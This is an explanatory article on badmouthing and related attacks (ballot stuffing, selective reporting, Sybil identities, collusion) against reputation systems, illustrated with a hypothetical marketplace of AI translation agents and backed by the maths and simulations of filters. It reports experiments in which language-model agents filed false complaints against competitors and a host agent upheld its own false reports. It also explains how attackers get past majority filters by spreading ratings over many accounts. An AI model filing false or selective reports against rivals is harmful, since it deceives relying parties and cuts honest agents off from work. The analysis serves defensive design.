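# Badmouthing in reputation systems and among AI agents

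## What a reputation system is and what badmouthing does to it

Badmouthing means giving unfairly negative reports about a rival to lower its standing, so that others avoid it. The term is used in research on reputation systems, which collect reports on participants' past conduct and show those reports, or a summary score, to others choosing whom to deal with. Star ratings on shopping and auction sites are a familiar example.

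Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2000), in *Reputation Systems*, explained why strangers need a reputation system to trade. Two people who trade repeatedly learn each other's habits, and each has a reason to behave well because the other can retaliate next time. Strangers on an auction site have no shared history and don't expect to trade again. A reputation system lets buyers leave an account of a sale even if they will never return to the seller, and the seller has a reason to behave well because future buyers will read it. Without such a system, buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad ones refuse to pay full price, good sellers leave, and the market fills with poor goods.

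Software now faces the same difficulty. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and writes messages toward a goal, such as getting a document translated within a budget. When agents from different companies hire one another, they deal with agents they have no history with. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a paper on markets among AI agents, treats a robust reputation system as critical to overcoming common market failures. It also distinguishes one agent's trust in another from the view that a whole community of agents shares. Badmouthing affects the shared view, which matters most to an agent that hasn't dealt with the other agent itself.

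### The parts of a reputation system

In a hypothetical marketplace, several translation agents, including Birch and Cedar, compete for work. Client agents, each acting for a person or a company, send documents, pay for the results and report on the work. One client agent needs a lease translated from Portuguese into English by evening and has never hired any of the translators.

The chain starts with an event, here Birch translating a user manual for another client and delivering it an hour late. The client then makes a report, in this case a rating from one to five stars. The client is the reporter and Birch is the target.

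Many events go unreported. Resnick and colleagues observed that eBay traders had little incentive to fill out a form, that they commonly negotiated before leaving a negative rating, and that fear of retaliation could keep an unhappy buyer quiet. So even when everyone is honest, the reports are a skewed sample of what happened. Some systems partly avoid this problem by recording events automatically, as when the marketplace logs Birch's delivery time. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, distinguish these direct observations from ratings that people enter by hand and from information that participants get second-hand.

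A rule then combines the reports. In 2000 eBay subtracted negative ratings from positive ones, while Amazon displayed an average. The choice of rule can change who ranks higher even when nobody lies. Suppose Birch has 90 positive ratings and 10 negative, and Cedar has 30 positive and none negative. Birch leads by 80 to 30 under subtraction, but Cedar leads under an average because all of its ratings are positive, compared with 90% of Birch's. The rule also determines which lies can work. As Hoffman and colleagues point out, dishonest negative reports have no effect under a rule that counts only positive ones, but such a rule also prevents honest clients from warning others about a bad translator.

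The result is a score, or a record if the system keeps the individual reports and comments visible. Scores lose detail. For example, eBay's totals did not show whether the ratings came from small sales or what reputations the raters had.

Finally, the client agent with the lease looks up Birch and Cedar and hires one of them. It is the relying agent, since it relies on reports of events it did not witness. Resnick and colleagues listed three conditions for a working system: participants must last long enough to expect future dealings, the system must capture and distribute feedback, and participants must use that feedback when they decide whom to trust. Badmouthing needs the same conditions. A false one-star rating does Birch no harm if clients ignore ratings, and it does less harm if Birch can drop its name and start again under another.

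### Badmouthing and related attacks

Suppose Cedar's operator persuades a few clients to give Birch one star for translations that were accurate and on time. Those clients are badmouthing Birch. If they also give Cedar five stars for work that it did badly or never did, they are ballot stuffing, which means giving unfairly positive reports to raise a participant's standing. Chrysanthos Dellarocas identified both as types of unfair rating in 2000 and proposed defences. *Safeguarding E-Commerce against Advisor Cheating Behaviors* (Zhang, 2012) credits him with the distinction and describes a case of ballot stuffing in which three men rated each other well several times and later sold a fake painting for a very high price.

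Either attack helps Cedar, because clients compare scores when choosing between translators. Ballot stuffing takes a little business from each of Cedar's competitors, while badmouthing takes business from Birch.

A client can also hurt Birch without saying anything false. Suppose Birch did forty jobs for this client and delivered two late. The client posts reports on the two late jobs and none on the other thirty-eight. This is selective reporting, which means passing on only true reports that hurt the target and withholding the favourable ones. Anyone who checks either report against the delivery log will find it correct.

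Collusion is coordination among reporters who present themselves as independent. Relying agents have good reason to give weight to agreement, because five clients who separately complain of mistranslated figures are better evidence than one. But if the five agreed on the complaint beforehand, their reports amount to only one opinion.

A single party can produce the same effect with Sybil identities, which are multiple accounts it runs that appear to be separate participants. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which showed that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about participants' resources and coordination. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) apply the term to AI agents in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government. They warn that where agents meet strangers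 on public networks with no shared authority, an adversary can easily manipulate whatever others infer from its behaviour.

Hoffman and colleagues sorted attacks on reputation systems into five classes, and badmouthing appears among them as slandering:

- Self-promoting: attackers falsely raise their own reputation. Ballot stuffing among colluders belongs here.
- Self-serving, or whitewashing: attackers shed a bad reputation, typically by returning under a new identity.
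- Slandering: attackers report false data to lower the reputation of others.
- Orchestrated: attackers combine strategies, for instance with one team slandering honest participants while another promotes itself.
- Denial of service: attackers stop the system from working, or lower their victims' reputations until the victims cannot use it.

This definition of slandering requires false data, so it does not cover the client who reports only Birch's two late deliveries. A designer who works from the survey's list could block every false report and still not stop that client.

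The survey treats slandering mainly as a group activity because a lone slanderer would probably have little effect in most systems. It makes an exception for markets with large sums at stake, where even a few negative reports can badly damage a participant's business. It also describes a trade-off that no rule avoids. If a rule reacts weakly to negative reports, a group of liars can do less harm to Birch, but a careless translator keeps its good score for longer. Slander can also protect an attacker. Many systems give more weight to reporters with good reputations, so a translator that has cheated its clients can slander them to make their complaints count for less.

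### Three channels open to an AI agent

An AI agent can harm a rival by sending a rating to a registry, a message to other agents, or a complaint to whoever can impose a sanction.

A registry is a shared database of participants and their ratings. *ERC-8004*, a draft standard by De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), provides one in which client agents give feedback on the agents they hire, much as in the translation marketplace. Most of the older research concerns this channel. Zhang's thesis, for example, defines a dishonest reporter as one who gives negative ratings to honest sellers or positive ratings to dishonest ones. Such an attacker can influence others only by choosing which number to send, about whom and when.

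When reputation spreads through written messages, an attacker can use reasons, details and tone. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a network of language-model agents that relies on such messages. After one agent acts, a witness broadcasts a judgement of the action in one of five graded tones. Agents that didn't see the action read the accumulated messages when they later decide how to treat the actor. Each reader's language model interprets and combines the messages itself, instead of a central authority computing a score by a fixed rule.

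Messages can also contain unverifiable claims, often about motive or intention, which the relying agent has no record to check against. For example, a client agent can check "Birch delivered late on Tuesday" against the delivery log, but the log can't confirm or refute "Birch takes less care over small clients because it does not expect them back", and the agent has no other record that could.

A complaint goes to a party with power over the target, such as the marketplace's operator. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) gave language-model agents in simulated competitive settings a way to report rule-breaking. In the simplest version, any report removed its target at once, and the target earned nothing from then on. Some agents filed false reports against competitors. Once an operator has removed Birch, even a client that would have discounted a bad rating cannot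 hire it. Much then depends on who judges the complaint, and the judge may be taking part in the badmouthing. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which a host ruled on reports, and a cheating host upheld all 55 of its own false ones.

### Why a malicious report can pass for an honest one

The client agent with the lease finds a one-star rating of Birch. The reporter may have blamed Birch for an error that was already in the original document. The reporter may be a law firm's agent that fails every translator for even one wrong clause. Or the reporter may be working for Cedar. The registry holds the same number in each case, so the client agent can't tell the cases apart without knowing about the job, the reporter's standards or the reporter's purpose.

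In *Information Theoretical Analysis of Unfair Rating Attacks under Subjectivity*, Wang, Muller and colleagues treat this as a loss of information. In their model, a reporter observes a fact O and sends a rating R. In the simple version, an honest reporter repeats the fact, while an attacker may send anything. The value of the rating is how much it reduces the relying agent's uncertainty about the fact, H(O) − H(O|R), where H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The value is zero when the probability of each rating is the same whatever the fact is.

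Honest disagreement helps the attacker, as a small example shows. Suppose every translation is either good or bad, and attackers always report the opposite of what they saw, which combines badmouthing with ballot stuffing. If honest reporters never err, attackers must make up half of all reporters before a single rating becomes worthless. Now suppose one honest reporter in five judges differently than the client would. Among eight reporters, three attackers are then enough. The three attackers and one of the five honest reporters call a good translation "bad", while the other four honest reporters call a bad translation "bad". Four of the eight reporters say "bad" in either case, so the client learns nothing from a "bad" rating.

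Wang and colleagues prove that a reputation system is less robust against attack when honest ratings are more subjective. They also cite earlier work on attackers who pose as honest reporters with unusual tastes. That disguise would suit an agent that can write a plausible explanation for its low rating.

A longer history helps the relying agent judge reports, though it is not always enough. Ye and Steinhardt found that judging reports one at a time could not separate occasional mistakes from systematic abuse, so they used each agent's record over many rounds. A record may not help against a group that behaves well toward everyone except one target. Hoffman and colleagues noted that such a group can be hard to distinguish from clients whom the target had actually served badly.

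Most of this research concerns ratings. Its use for language-model agents depends on whether the older model, in which false ratings pass through a fixed rule and lower a score, describes what these agents can do to a rival and what they do in practice. It also depends on how their reports differ from human rumour. Resnick and colleagues saw online feedback as a faster and more orderly form of the word of mouth people had always used to decide whom to trust. But people also spread rumours to cut someone off from friends. Psychologists call it relational aggression when one person harms another through that person's relationships, for instance by rumour or exclusion. It is not obvious that a translation agent has any relationships to lose besides those with its customers.

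## Theory: how few false ratings lower a score, and who gains

Suppose the translation marketplace shows clients each translator's mean rating on a scale from 0 to 100. Birch has 50 ratings with a mean of 95. Cedar has 50 ratings with a mean of 80 and loses clients to Birch. Cedar's operator can close the gap by arranging false ratings of 0 for Birch or false ratings of 100 for Cedar.

### What a false rating does to a mean

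Call the number of ratings n and their mean m, so that they add up to nm. If k zeros arrive, the total stays the same while the number of ratings grows to n + k. The mean falls to a chosen level t when nm/(n + k) = t, which gives

k = n(m − t)/t.

A top rating adds 100 points to the total, so the mean rises to t when (nm + 100k)/(n + k) = t, which gives

k = n(t − m)/(100 − t).

Lowering Birch from 95 to 80 takes 50 × 15/80 = 9.4 false ratings of 0, so 10 in practice. Raising Cedar from 80 to 95 takes 50 × 15/5 = 150 ratings of 100. Raising Cedar takes more ratings because a rating moves a mean more the further it is from that mean. A 0 is 95 points below Birch's starting mean, while a 100 is only 20 points above Cedar's mean at the start and 5 points above it by the end.

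Lowering a mean score by a given amount takes fewer false ratings than raising it by the same amount only if the score starts above 50. Below 50, raising it takes fewer. The advantage of badmouthing also shrinks as the number of targets grows. If fifteen translators with Birch's record stood above Cedar, pulling all of them down to 80 would take 150 false ratings, as many as Cedar would need to reach 95.

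The number of false ratings needed to lower a score by a given amount also grows in proportion to n, the number of existing ratings. A single zero brings a new translator with 4 ratings and a mean of 95 below 80, but it takes 938 zeros to do the same to a translator with 5,000 ratings and the same mean. Newcomers are therefore the easiest targets, and a marketplace that shows only recent ratings makes established translators similarly vulnerable.

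Good ratings from later work dilute the ten zeros slowly. If Birch's later clients rate it 95 on average, it needs 890 more ratings to bring its score back to 94.

An attacker may prefer false ratings that could be mistaken for honest disappointment. If the false ratings are 60 instead of 0, each one lowers the mean less, so Cedar's operator needs 38 of them to bring Birch below 80.

### Unbounded scales and medians

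These figures depend on the scale having a minimum rating. If reporters could enter any number, a single rating of −670 would lower Birch's score from 95 to 80. No number of honest ratings can protect a mean on such a scale, because the attacker can always enter a lower rating.

A running total like the one eBay used in 2000 has no limit either, but each report can move it by only one point. If Birch leads Cedar 80 to 30, Cedar's operator can erase the lead with fifty negative reports on Birch or fifty positive ones on Cedar. Against a single rival, the two attacks need the same number of reports under this rule.

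A median is much harder to move. It is the middle rating when all the ratings are sorted, so an extremely low rating counts no more than a mildly low one. Suppose Birch's 50 honest ratings are spread evenly between 90 and 100. Ten zeros lower the median from 95 to 94, and even 49 zeros lower it only to 90, the lowest honest rating. The median drops below every honest rating only when there are at least as many false ratings as honest ones.

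The median achieves this by limiting the effect of any minority of ratings, including honest ones. A translator that earns 95 on thirty jobs and 0 on twenty has a mean of 57 but a median of 95, the same median as one that earns 95 on every job. A client with an important lease to translate would want to know about the twenty failures, but a marketplace that adopts the median to stop badmouthing also hides them.

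### Beta scores and weighted reporters

Many research systems record each dealing as simply good or bad. Zhang (2011), in *Extensive Experimental Validation of a Personalized Approach for Coping with Unfair Ratings*, describes one of the standard ways to turn such records into a score, the beta reputation system of Jøsang and Ismail. It starts from the assumption that, before any reports arrive, every success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After r good and s bad reports, the expected success rate is

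(r + 1)/(r + s + 2).

A translator with no reports starts at 0.5, and one with 7 good reports and 1 bad has 8/10, or 0.8. The formula gives the share of good reports after adding one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one, which keeps a newcomer from reaching 1 or 0 after a single report.

With 48 good and 2 bad reports, Birch has a beta score of 49/52, or 0.94. Ten false bad reports lower it to 49/62, or 0.79. The beta score is about as easy to damage as the ordinary mean, because the two imaginary reports it adds make little difference beside fifty real ones.

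A relying agent can limit the damage by giving less weight to reporters it distrusts. If it counts the ten false reports at one fifth of their weight, they add only 2 to s, and Birch's score is 49/54, or 0.91. The right weight is hard to find. Zhang describes a model, TRAVOS, in which a buyer estimates a reporter's accuracy from what happened when the buyer followed similar advice before. The beta formula gives the reporter an accuracy of 4/5 after three successful dealings and no failures, and 1/5 after three failures and no successes.

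That method needs experience, as Zhang points out, and a new buyer has none. It also detects false praise better than false complaints. A client that believes false praise of Cedar hires Cedar, receives a bad translation and learns that the reporter was wrong. A client that believes a false complaint about Birch hires another translator and never sees the work that would have disproved the complaint. Badmouthers can therefore keep a good record for accuracy unless some clients hire Birch despite its score or the marketplace tests translators itself.

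### Selective reporting with true reports only

Weights based on accuracy do not protect a score from a reporter that never lies but leaves out good results. Suppose Birch has done twenty jobs for a client, eighteen good and two bad, and nobody else has rated Birch. If the client reports all twenty, Birch's score is 19/22, or 0.86. If the client reports only the two bad jobs, the score is 1/4, or 0.25. Every report is true in both cases and would pass a proof-of-purchase check.

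Other clients' reports reduce the effect of selective reporting but do not remove it. Suppose Birch has 48 good and 2 bad reports, and five more clients each have 18 good dealings with Birch and 2 bad ones. If all five report everything, Birch's score is 139/152, or 0.91. If they report only the bad dealings, it is 49/62, or 0.79, so the ten true reports lower it as much as the ten false ones did.

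*Decentralized Trust Management* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) defines a dishonest rating as one that depends on who the target is instead of on the quality of the service. The ten ratings don't meet this definition, because each follows the quality of a real job and only the decision to post it depended on the target. They didn't meet the definition of slandering either.

To detect the pattern, a marketplace needs a record of the jobs that nobody reported on. Two bad reports from a client who has completed twenty jobs with Birch look quite different from two bad reports after two jobs. The marketplace can't tell from its log whether the other eighteen jobs were good, since clients also stay silent out of indifference. But it could compare how often the client reports on Birch with how often the client reports on others, or accept a client's reports only if the client reports on every job.

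### When a rival gains

A low score for Birch earns Cedar nothing unless some of Birch's lost clients hire Cedar. Let D be the number of jobs that Birch loses, v the profit on each job, and a the share of those jobs that goes to Cedar. On the cost side are k ratings at a price of c each, and a penalty F that the marketplace imposes with probability q. Badmouthing pays Cedar when

D × v × a > k × c + q × F.

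Researchers can measure two of these terms directly: the price of a rating, from transactions in an agent registry, and the effect of a penalty, from experiments with language-model agents. The numbers here only illustrate the condition. Suppose Birch loses 60 jobs because of ten false ratings, and each job is worth $2 in profit to whoever does it. The ratings cost 50 cents each, and Cedar's operator faces a 5% risk of losing a $400 deposit. The attack therefore costs $5 for the ratings plus $20 in expected penalty.

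If Birch and Cedar are the only translators and every lost client still needs one, Cedar gets all 60 jobs and earns $120, a net gain of $95. If there are 21 translators and the other twenty split the lost jobs evenly, Cedar gets three jobs worth $6 and loses $19 on the attack. The other nineteen receive most of the benefit and pay nothing. With these numbers, the attack loses money once there are six or more translators.

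With ballot stuffing, all the jobs that a better score attracts go to Cedar, and none go to its competitors. If 150 false top ratings also brought Cedar 60 jobs, they would earn it $120 and cost $75 plus the same $20 risk, for a net gain of $25 in a market of any size. Cedar's operator would therefore gain more from slandering Birch in the market of two, but more from inflating Cedar's own score in the market of 21.

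The number of sellers matters less than how Birch's lost clients choose a replacement. If most clients take the next translator on the list, and Cedar is next, Cedar gets nearly all the lost jobs even among a hundred sellers. Common ownership also raises the gain. An operator that runs ten of the twenty remaining translators would get half of Birch's lost jobs, worth $60, and make a $35 profit. But clients who read a page of complaints may give up on machine translation, which leaves less for Cedar in any market.

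Birch's loss can be far larger than Cedar's gain. In a simple model from *Network Economics*, a set of lectures by Loiseau (2016), players meet in random pairs. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, a player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1, and two players who cheat each other earn nothing. When players share reputations, cooperation can last if they value the next round at least half as much as the present one. When each player remembers only its own past partners, and there are 99 of them, it must value the next round about 99.5% as much. Sharing reputations lowers the threshold because a player who cheats loses everyone's cooperation at once. For the same reason, an honest player with a false mark on a shared record can lose its earnings with all 99 partners, while a private grudge affects only its earnings with the partner who holds it.

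A slandered player may be able to start again under a new name. Loiseau notes that an entry fee can stop cheats from doing the same. In the model, a cheat earns 1 more than a cooperator in the round where it cheats, so a fee slightly above 1 removes the advantage. An honest player with a false mark would willingly pay that much to escape it. A registry that permanently ties every agent to a verified owner would instead prevent both cheats and victims of badmouthing from shedding their records.

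### Which scores resist Sybil identities

False ratings are easier to produce if one party can create many reporters. In *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007) name this as one of three strategic threats. The other two are returning under a new name and giving careless or dishonest feedback. The central results come from Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman, who asked in 2005 which scoring functions give an attacker no reason to create fake identities.

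Their model represents reports as a network. Each participant is a point, and a link from one to another carries a number of zero or more for how much the first trusts the second. A reputation function turns the network into scores. The attacker may create any number of identities and choose the links that start from them, but it cannot make honest participants trust them. Cheng and Friedman distinguished two kinds of resistance:

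- A function is value-sybilproof if an attacker cannot use fake identities to obtain a higher score than it had.
- A function is rank-sybilproof if an attacker cannot use them to overtake anyone who stood above it.

Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric function is rank-sybilproof, apart from useless ones that give everybody the same score. A function is symmetric, as Traupman puts it, if reputations do not change when the participants are relabelled. Scores then depend only on the pattern of links, and a participant's score is the same whoever looks it up. PageRank, the method that Google's founders devised to rank web pages by the links between them, is symmetric.

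In the proof, suppose Birch ranks above Cedar. Cedar's operator builds a copy of the entire network out of fake identities and joins it to the original at Cedar. The two halves now have the same shape, so a symmetric function must give the fake Birch the same score as the real one. Cedar's operator therefore controls an identity that ties with Birch. Loiseau also gives a stronger version of the theorem that holds even if the attacker may add only one identity, which matters because copying a whole market seems impractical.

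A participant can sometimes improve its own rank without fake identities, by misreporting how much it trusts others. Loiseau shows that this is possible for some participant in some network under any symmetric function in which an extra link to a participant never lowers its rank.

Functions that start from a particular client's point of view can do better. One of them, max-flow, treats links as pipes and measures how much trust can flow from the client to each translator. Loiseau lists it as value-sybilproof but not rank-sybilproof, a distinction that matters for badmouthing. Suppose translators also subcontract to one another and so have opinions of each other's work. The client trusts Cedar with capacity 5 and Birch with capacity 2, and Cedar trusts Birch with capacity 4. Birch receives 2 directly and 4 through Cedar, so its score of 6 ranks above Cedar's 5. If Cedar withdraws its trust,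 Birch drops to 2. Cedar's score stays at 5, but it now ranks first. Cedar can hide the withdrawal by moving its endorsement of Birch to a second account that no client trusts.

By contrast, *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) calls max-flow both value- and rank-sybilproof. Its argument is about how high a fake identity's own score can climb, which the example doesn't contradict. But the example shows that an attacker can also change the ranking by lowering someone else's score, so Loiseau's classification is safer to use when analysing badmouthing.

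A function based on shortest paths resists both kinds of attack. It gives each link a length, shorter for greater trust, and ranks translators by their distance from the client. If Birch is closer to the client than Cedar, the shortest path to Birch cannot pass through Cedar, because everyone along that path is closer to the client than Birch is. So nothing Cedar reports can move Birch below Cedar in the ranking. Fake identities do not help Cedar, because clients can reach them only through the links Cedar already had. But the function ignores most of the evidence. If one trusted contact vouches for Birch, complaints from everyone else make no difference, even if they are true.

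Resistance to overtaking is also a narrow goal. Stannat and colleagues proposed comparing the total an attacker's identities obtain with what the attacker earned through real work. Max-flow fails by that standard. Cedar could open a hundred accounts and link each to its own account with capacity 5, giving each a score of 5. No account outranks Cedar, but if the marketplace weights complaints by the reporter's score, the accounts can bring 500 units of weight against Birch, compared with 5 from Cedar alone.

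These theorems describe badmouthing only in part. Links in the model carry positive trust or none, so an attacker can withhold trust from Birch but cannot subtract from the trust that others give, as an attacker could in a marketplace that accepts one-star ratings. The results also assume that new identities are free. Traupman mentions schemes that require users to complete a computation or pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to stop automated sign-ups, before they can open an account. In a marketplace of AI agents, requiring a computation would still work, but a CAPTCHA would be little use because the honest participants are software too.

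### Paying reporters for honesty

An operator could also try to reward honest reports more than false ones. This is simple when the truth later becomes public. For example, a weather forecaster's pay can depend on whether it rained. But nobody announces the true quality of Birch's translations, so the operator can only compare each client's report with other clients' reports.

Paying two clients whenever they agree rewards them for repeating the common opinion. In an example from Loiseau that fits the translation market, half of the translators are high quality and half are low quality. Clients have a good experience with a high-quality translator 85% of the time and with a low-quality one 45% of the time. After a bad experience, a client should suspect that the translator is low quality, but the next client still has a 54% chance of a good experience. A client who wants the bonus for agreement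 will therefore report "good" after a bad job.

Peer prediction corrects for this. The operator treats each report as a forecast of what another client, the reference reporter, will say about the same translator. A report of "good" becomes a forecast that the reference reporter has a 71% chance of saying "good", and a report of "bad" becomes a forecast of 54%. The operator pays the client who made the report according to the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the reference reporter's actual answer. Under this rule, clients maximise their expected pay when the forecast matches their true belief.

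After a good job, an honest report scores −0.60 points on average and a false "bad" scores −0.67. After a bad job, an honest report scores −0.69 and a false "good" scores −0.76. Truthful reporting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The operator can add a fixed number of points to every score so that none is negative.

However, a lone badmouther loses only about 0.065 points per false report. In the market of two translators, Cedar's operator stood to make a $95 profit from ten false ratings, so it could offer reporters up to $9.50 for each. To outbid the operator, the marketplace would have to pay about $147 per point. The payment for one report would then vary by more than $130 depending on another client's report, even though a translator earns only $2 per job.

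Colluders can profit from false reports more easily. Loiseau notes two other equilibria, in which everyone always reports "good" or everyone always reports "bad", though he considers them less likely. In his example, reporters who all say "good" earn −0.34 each, more than the −0.63 that honest reporters average. Those who all say "bad" earn −0.77, less than the honest average, but a member who says "good" instead gets −1.24. A ring whose members serve as one another's reference reporters can use both equilibria. If each member reports "good" once for Cedar and "bad" once for Birch, the average is −0.55, so the marketplace pays the ring more than it pays honest clients.

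Choosing reference reporters at random from the whole market makes this harder, but a fairly small ring can still undermine honest reporting. Suppose some clients always call Birch bad and everyone else reports truthfully. Once the ring makes up about 12% of possible reference reporters, a client who had a good experience with Birch and knows about the ring expects to earn more by saying "bad", so the payments encourage honest clients to join in. Peer prediction also requires that the operator and the reporters share the same correct estimates of how common good translators are and how often they satisfy clients, which is hard to achieve in a new market.

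### How much depends on the reporter's motives

Peer prediction works only on reporters that respond to payment. The repeated game makes the same assumption, since its players cooperate because they want future earnings. A language-model agent may not respond to payment. An agent that misreads a document will file the same mistaken complaint whether it is paid $1 or $100 for honesty. If the money goes to its operator and the agent's instructions never mention it, payment can work only by giving the operator a reason to change the instructions or replace the agent. Similarly, Cedar's operator can use the gain condition to work out whether badmouthing would be profitable, but not to predict the behaviour of an agent that slanders a rival at a loss or declines to do so when it would profit.

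A rater's motive doesn't affect the arithmetic. Ten zeros lower Birch from 95 to 79 whether they come from Cedar's allies, confused agents or clients with impossible standards. Two bad reports out of twenty dealings give the same 0.25 whether the client withheld reports on the other eighteen on purpose or its software files reports only when something goes wrong. Cheng and Friedman's results also hold for any reporter, because they concern which changes to the network can alter a score or a ranking, not whether anyone will make those changes.

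A designer who doesn't know what kind of reporters to expect can therefore aim to limit the damage they do, whatever their motives. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) accept that attackers will create Sybil identities, and they limit how much attackers gain from them. In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2014) proposed a protocol that limits the harm each user, whether malicious or incompetent, can do to honest users.

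## Simulations of colluding raters and of filters against them

A marketplace can also try to remove false ratings before it computes a score. Since 2000, researchers have proposed many filters for this and tested most of them in simulated markets, where the experimenter knows which raters lie.

### Hiding names from raters

Dellarocas proposed two defences in 2000, the first against badmouthing. The marketplace shows clients each translator's record but hides its name. A client working for Cedar then can't tell whether it has hired Birch, so it can't single Birch out for a bad rating. This assumes that the name stays hidden for the whole job, which is hard to ensure if a translator's prices or style are recognisable.

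Hiding names doesn't prevent ballot stuffing, because Cedar can identify itself to its allies, for instance with an agreed phrase in its delivery note. The second defence, which targets this false praise, sorts a translator's ratings into a lower and a higher group and discards the higher group as unfair. Zhang notes that this approach can't effectively handle unfairly low ratings. If ten zeros reach Birch despite the hidden names, its fifty honest ratings around 95 form the higher group, which the marketplace discards. The clustering therefore depends on the hidden names having already stopped the badmouthing.

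### Discarding reports that disagree with the majority

In 2004 Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska added a filter to the beta reputation system. For each reporter, the filter calculates the range of success rates compatible with that reporter's ratings of the translator, leaving out the most extreme 1% at each end. For a reporter with 7 good reports and 1 bad one, the range is 0.45 to 0.98. If the translator's overall score falls outside the range, the filter discards all of that reporter's ratings of the translator. It then recalculates the score and repeats the check until it has no more ratings to discard.

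Zhang notes that the filter works only when a significant majority of ratings are fair. Even with such a majority, it can fail if attackers spread their ratings over many accounts. Suppose Birch has 48 good reports and 2 bad ones. One regular client filed 20 of the good reports, and 30 other clients filed one report each. Cedar's operator adds 10 false bad reports, which lowers Birch's score to 0.79.

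If all ten bad reports come from one account, they are compatible only with success rates below 0.34, and the filter discards them. If they come from ten accounts, each account's single bad report is compatible with any rate up to 0.90, so the filter keeps all ten. But it discards the regular client's 20 good reports, which are compatible only with rates above 0.80, and Birch's score falls further, to 29/42, or 0.69.

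The filter can also remove honest complaints. Before the attack, Birch's score was 0.94, above the limit of 0.90 for a single bad report, so the filter would have discarded the reports from the two clients who really received bad translations.

### Weighting reporters by the client's own experience

TRAVOS estimates a reporter's accuracy from how the client's dealings went after that reporter's earlier advice. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bands and counts only earlier advice in the same band as the new report. When a reporter gives Birch a low score, the client looks at how its dealings went after that reporter's other low scores. A reporter therefore can't make its false complaints more credible by giving accurate praise. However, clients seldom hire a translator after a bad report, so they have few such dealings to learn from.

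TRAVOS also assumes that sellers behave consistently. In an example from Zhang, a reporter honestly recommends a seller that later starts to cheat. A client follows the recommendation, has a bad experience and wrongly concludes that the reporter was unfair.

In the personalised approach, which Zhang developed with Robin Cohen, a client checks how closely a reporter's ratings match its own for sellers that both have rated, and how closely the reporter agrees with the majority of other reporters. With few shared sellers, the client relies mainly on the second comparison, and once it has enough shared sellers it uses only the first. The approach therefore depends on an honest majority while the client is new. After that, it works only if reporters who are honest about shared sellers are also honest about the others.

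In *TrustGuard*, Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu considered a simpler rule, which gives more weight to reporters with a good reputation for their own services. They warned that a participant can provide good services and still send malicious reports about its competitors, as Cedar might. Their alternative weights each report by the similarity between the reporter and the participant using the report, calculated as 1 minus the root-mean-square difference between their ratings of everyone they have both dealt with. In a simulated network of 1,024 participants, this worked better than the simpler rule when attackers were numerous or colluded.

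An attacker with only one target can still get past this filter. Suppose Cedar's ally rates two other translators exactly as the client did and gives Birch a 0. If the client has never hired Birch, its similarity to the ally is 1, and the false rating gets full weight. If the client has rated Birch 0.9, the similarity drops to 0.48, but a client that has already hired Birch needs the report less.

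### Four filters under six attacks

In *Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared four filters in one simulated market. The market had 20 buyers, 10 honest sellers and 10 dishonest sellers. Two large sellers, one honest and one dishonest, competed for half of all purchases. Each buyer bought once a day for 100 days, and honest buyers used a filter to choose between the two large sellers. The researchers ran each combination of filter and attack 50 times.

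The attackers rated honest sellers down and dishonest ones up, so the test mixed badmouthing with ballot stuffing. They did this in three ways:

- Constant: attackers give unfair ratings from the start.
- Camouflage: attackers rate the smaller sellers fairly until they have gained credibility, then give unfair ratings.
- Whitewashing: each attacker gives one unfair rating and opens a new account the next day.

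The first version of each attack had 6 attackers among the 20 buyers, and the second, which the experimenters called a Sybil attack, had 14.

The table gives average scores, where 1 means honest buyers always chose the honest large seller and −1 means they always chose the dishonest one. Random variation in the number of purchases can push a score slightly past these limits. The last three rows show combinations of two filters.

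| Filter | Constant | Camouflage | Whitewashing | Sybil, constant | Sybil, camouflage | Sybil, whitewashing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta with majority filter | 0.84 | 0.87 | −0.48 | −0.98 | −0.63 | −0.60 |
| iCLUB | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.16 |
| TRAVOS | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.60 | −1.00 |
| Personalised | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.67 | −1.00 |
| Majority filter, then personalised | 0.89 | 0.88 | −0.34 | −0.96 | −0.53 | −0.58 |
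| TRAVOS, then majority filter | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.91 | −0.57 | 0.98 |
| Personalised, then majority filter | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

All four single filters coped with six constant attackers, but none coped with all six types of attack. The majority filter failed against whitewashing even though 14 of the 20 buyers were honest. Its score of −0.48 means that about a quarter of the purchases went to the honest seller. As in the Birch example, the filter failed because honest buyers build up long records that it rejects, while each attacking account has only one rating.

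TRAVOS and the personalised approach worked almost perfectly against six whitewashers but failed completely against 14. An account that gives only one rating leaves nothing to compare with the buyer's own experience, so neither method could reduce its weight by much. Zhang and colleagues show with an example why a small reduction isn't enough. If 6 honest buyers have a weight of 0.6 each and 14 attackers have 0.4 each, an honest seller gets a score of 0.41. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the same ratings would give it 0.73.

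Attackers who camouflaged themselves by behaving well at first were sometimes less effective than those who attacked constantly. The filter iCLUB keeps the reporters whose ratings resemble the buyer's own, and follows the majority when the buyer has too little experience. It scored 0.95 against 14 camouflaged attackers but −0.09 against 14 constant ones. While the camouflaged attackers were behaving well, honest buyers had time to find the honest seller and kept going back to it. In a market with many newcomers, an attacker would keep finding buyers without that experience.

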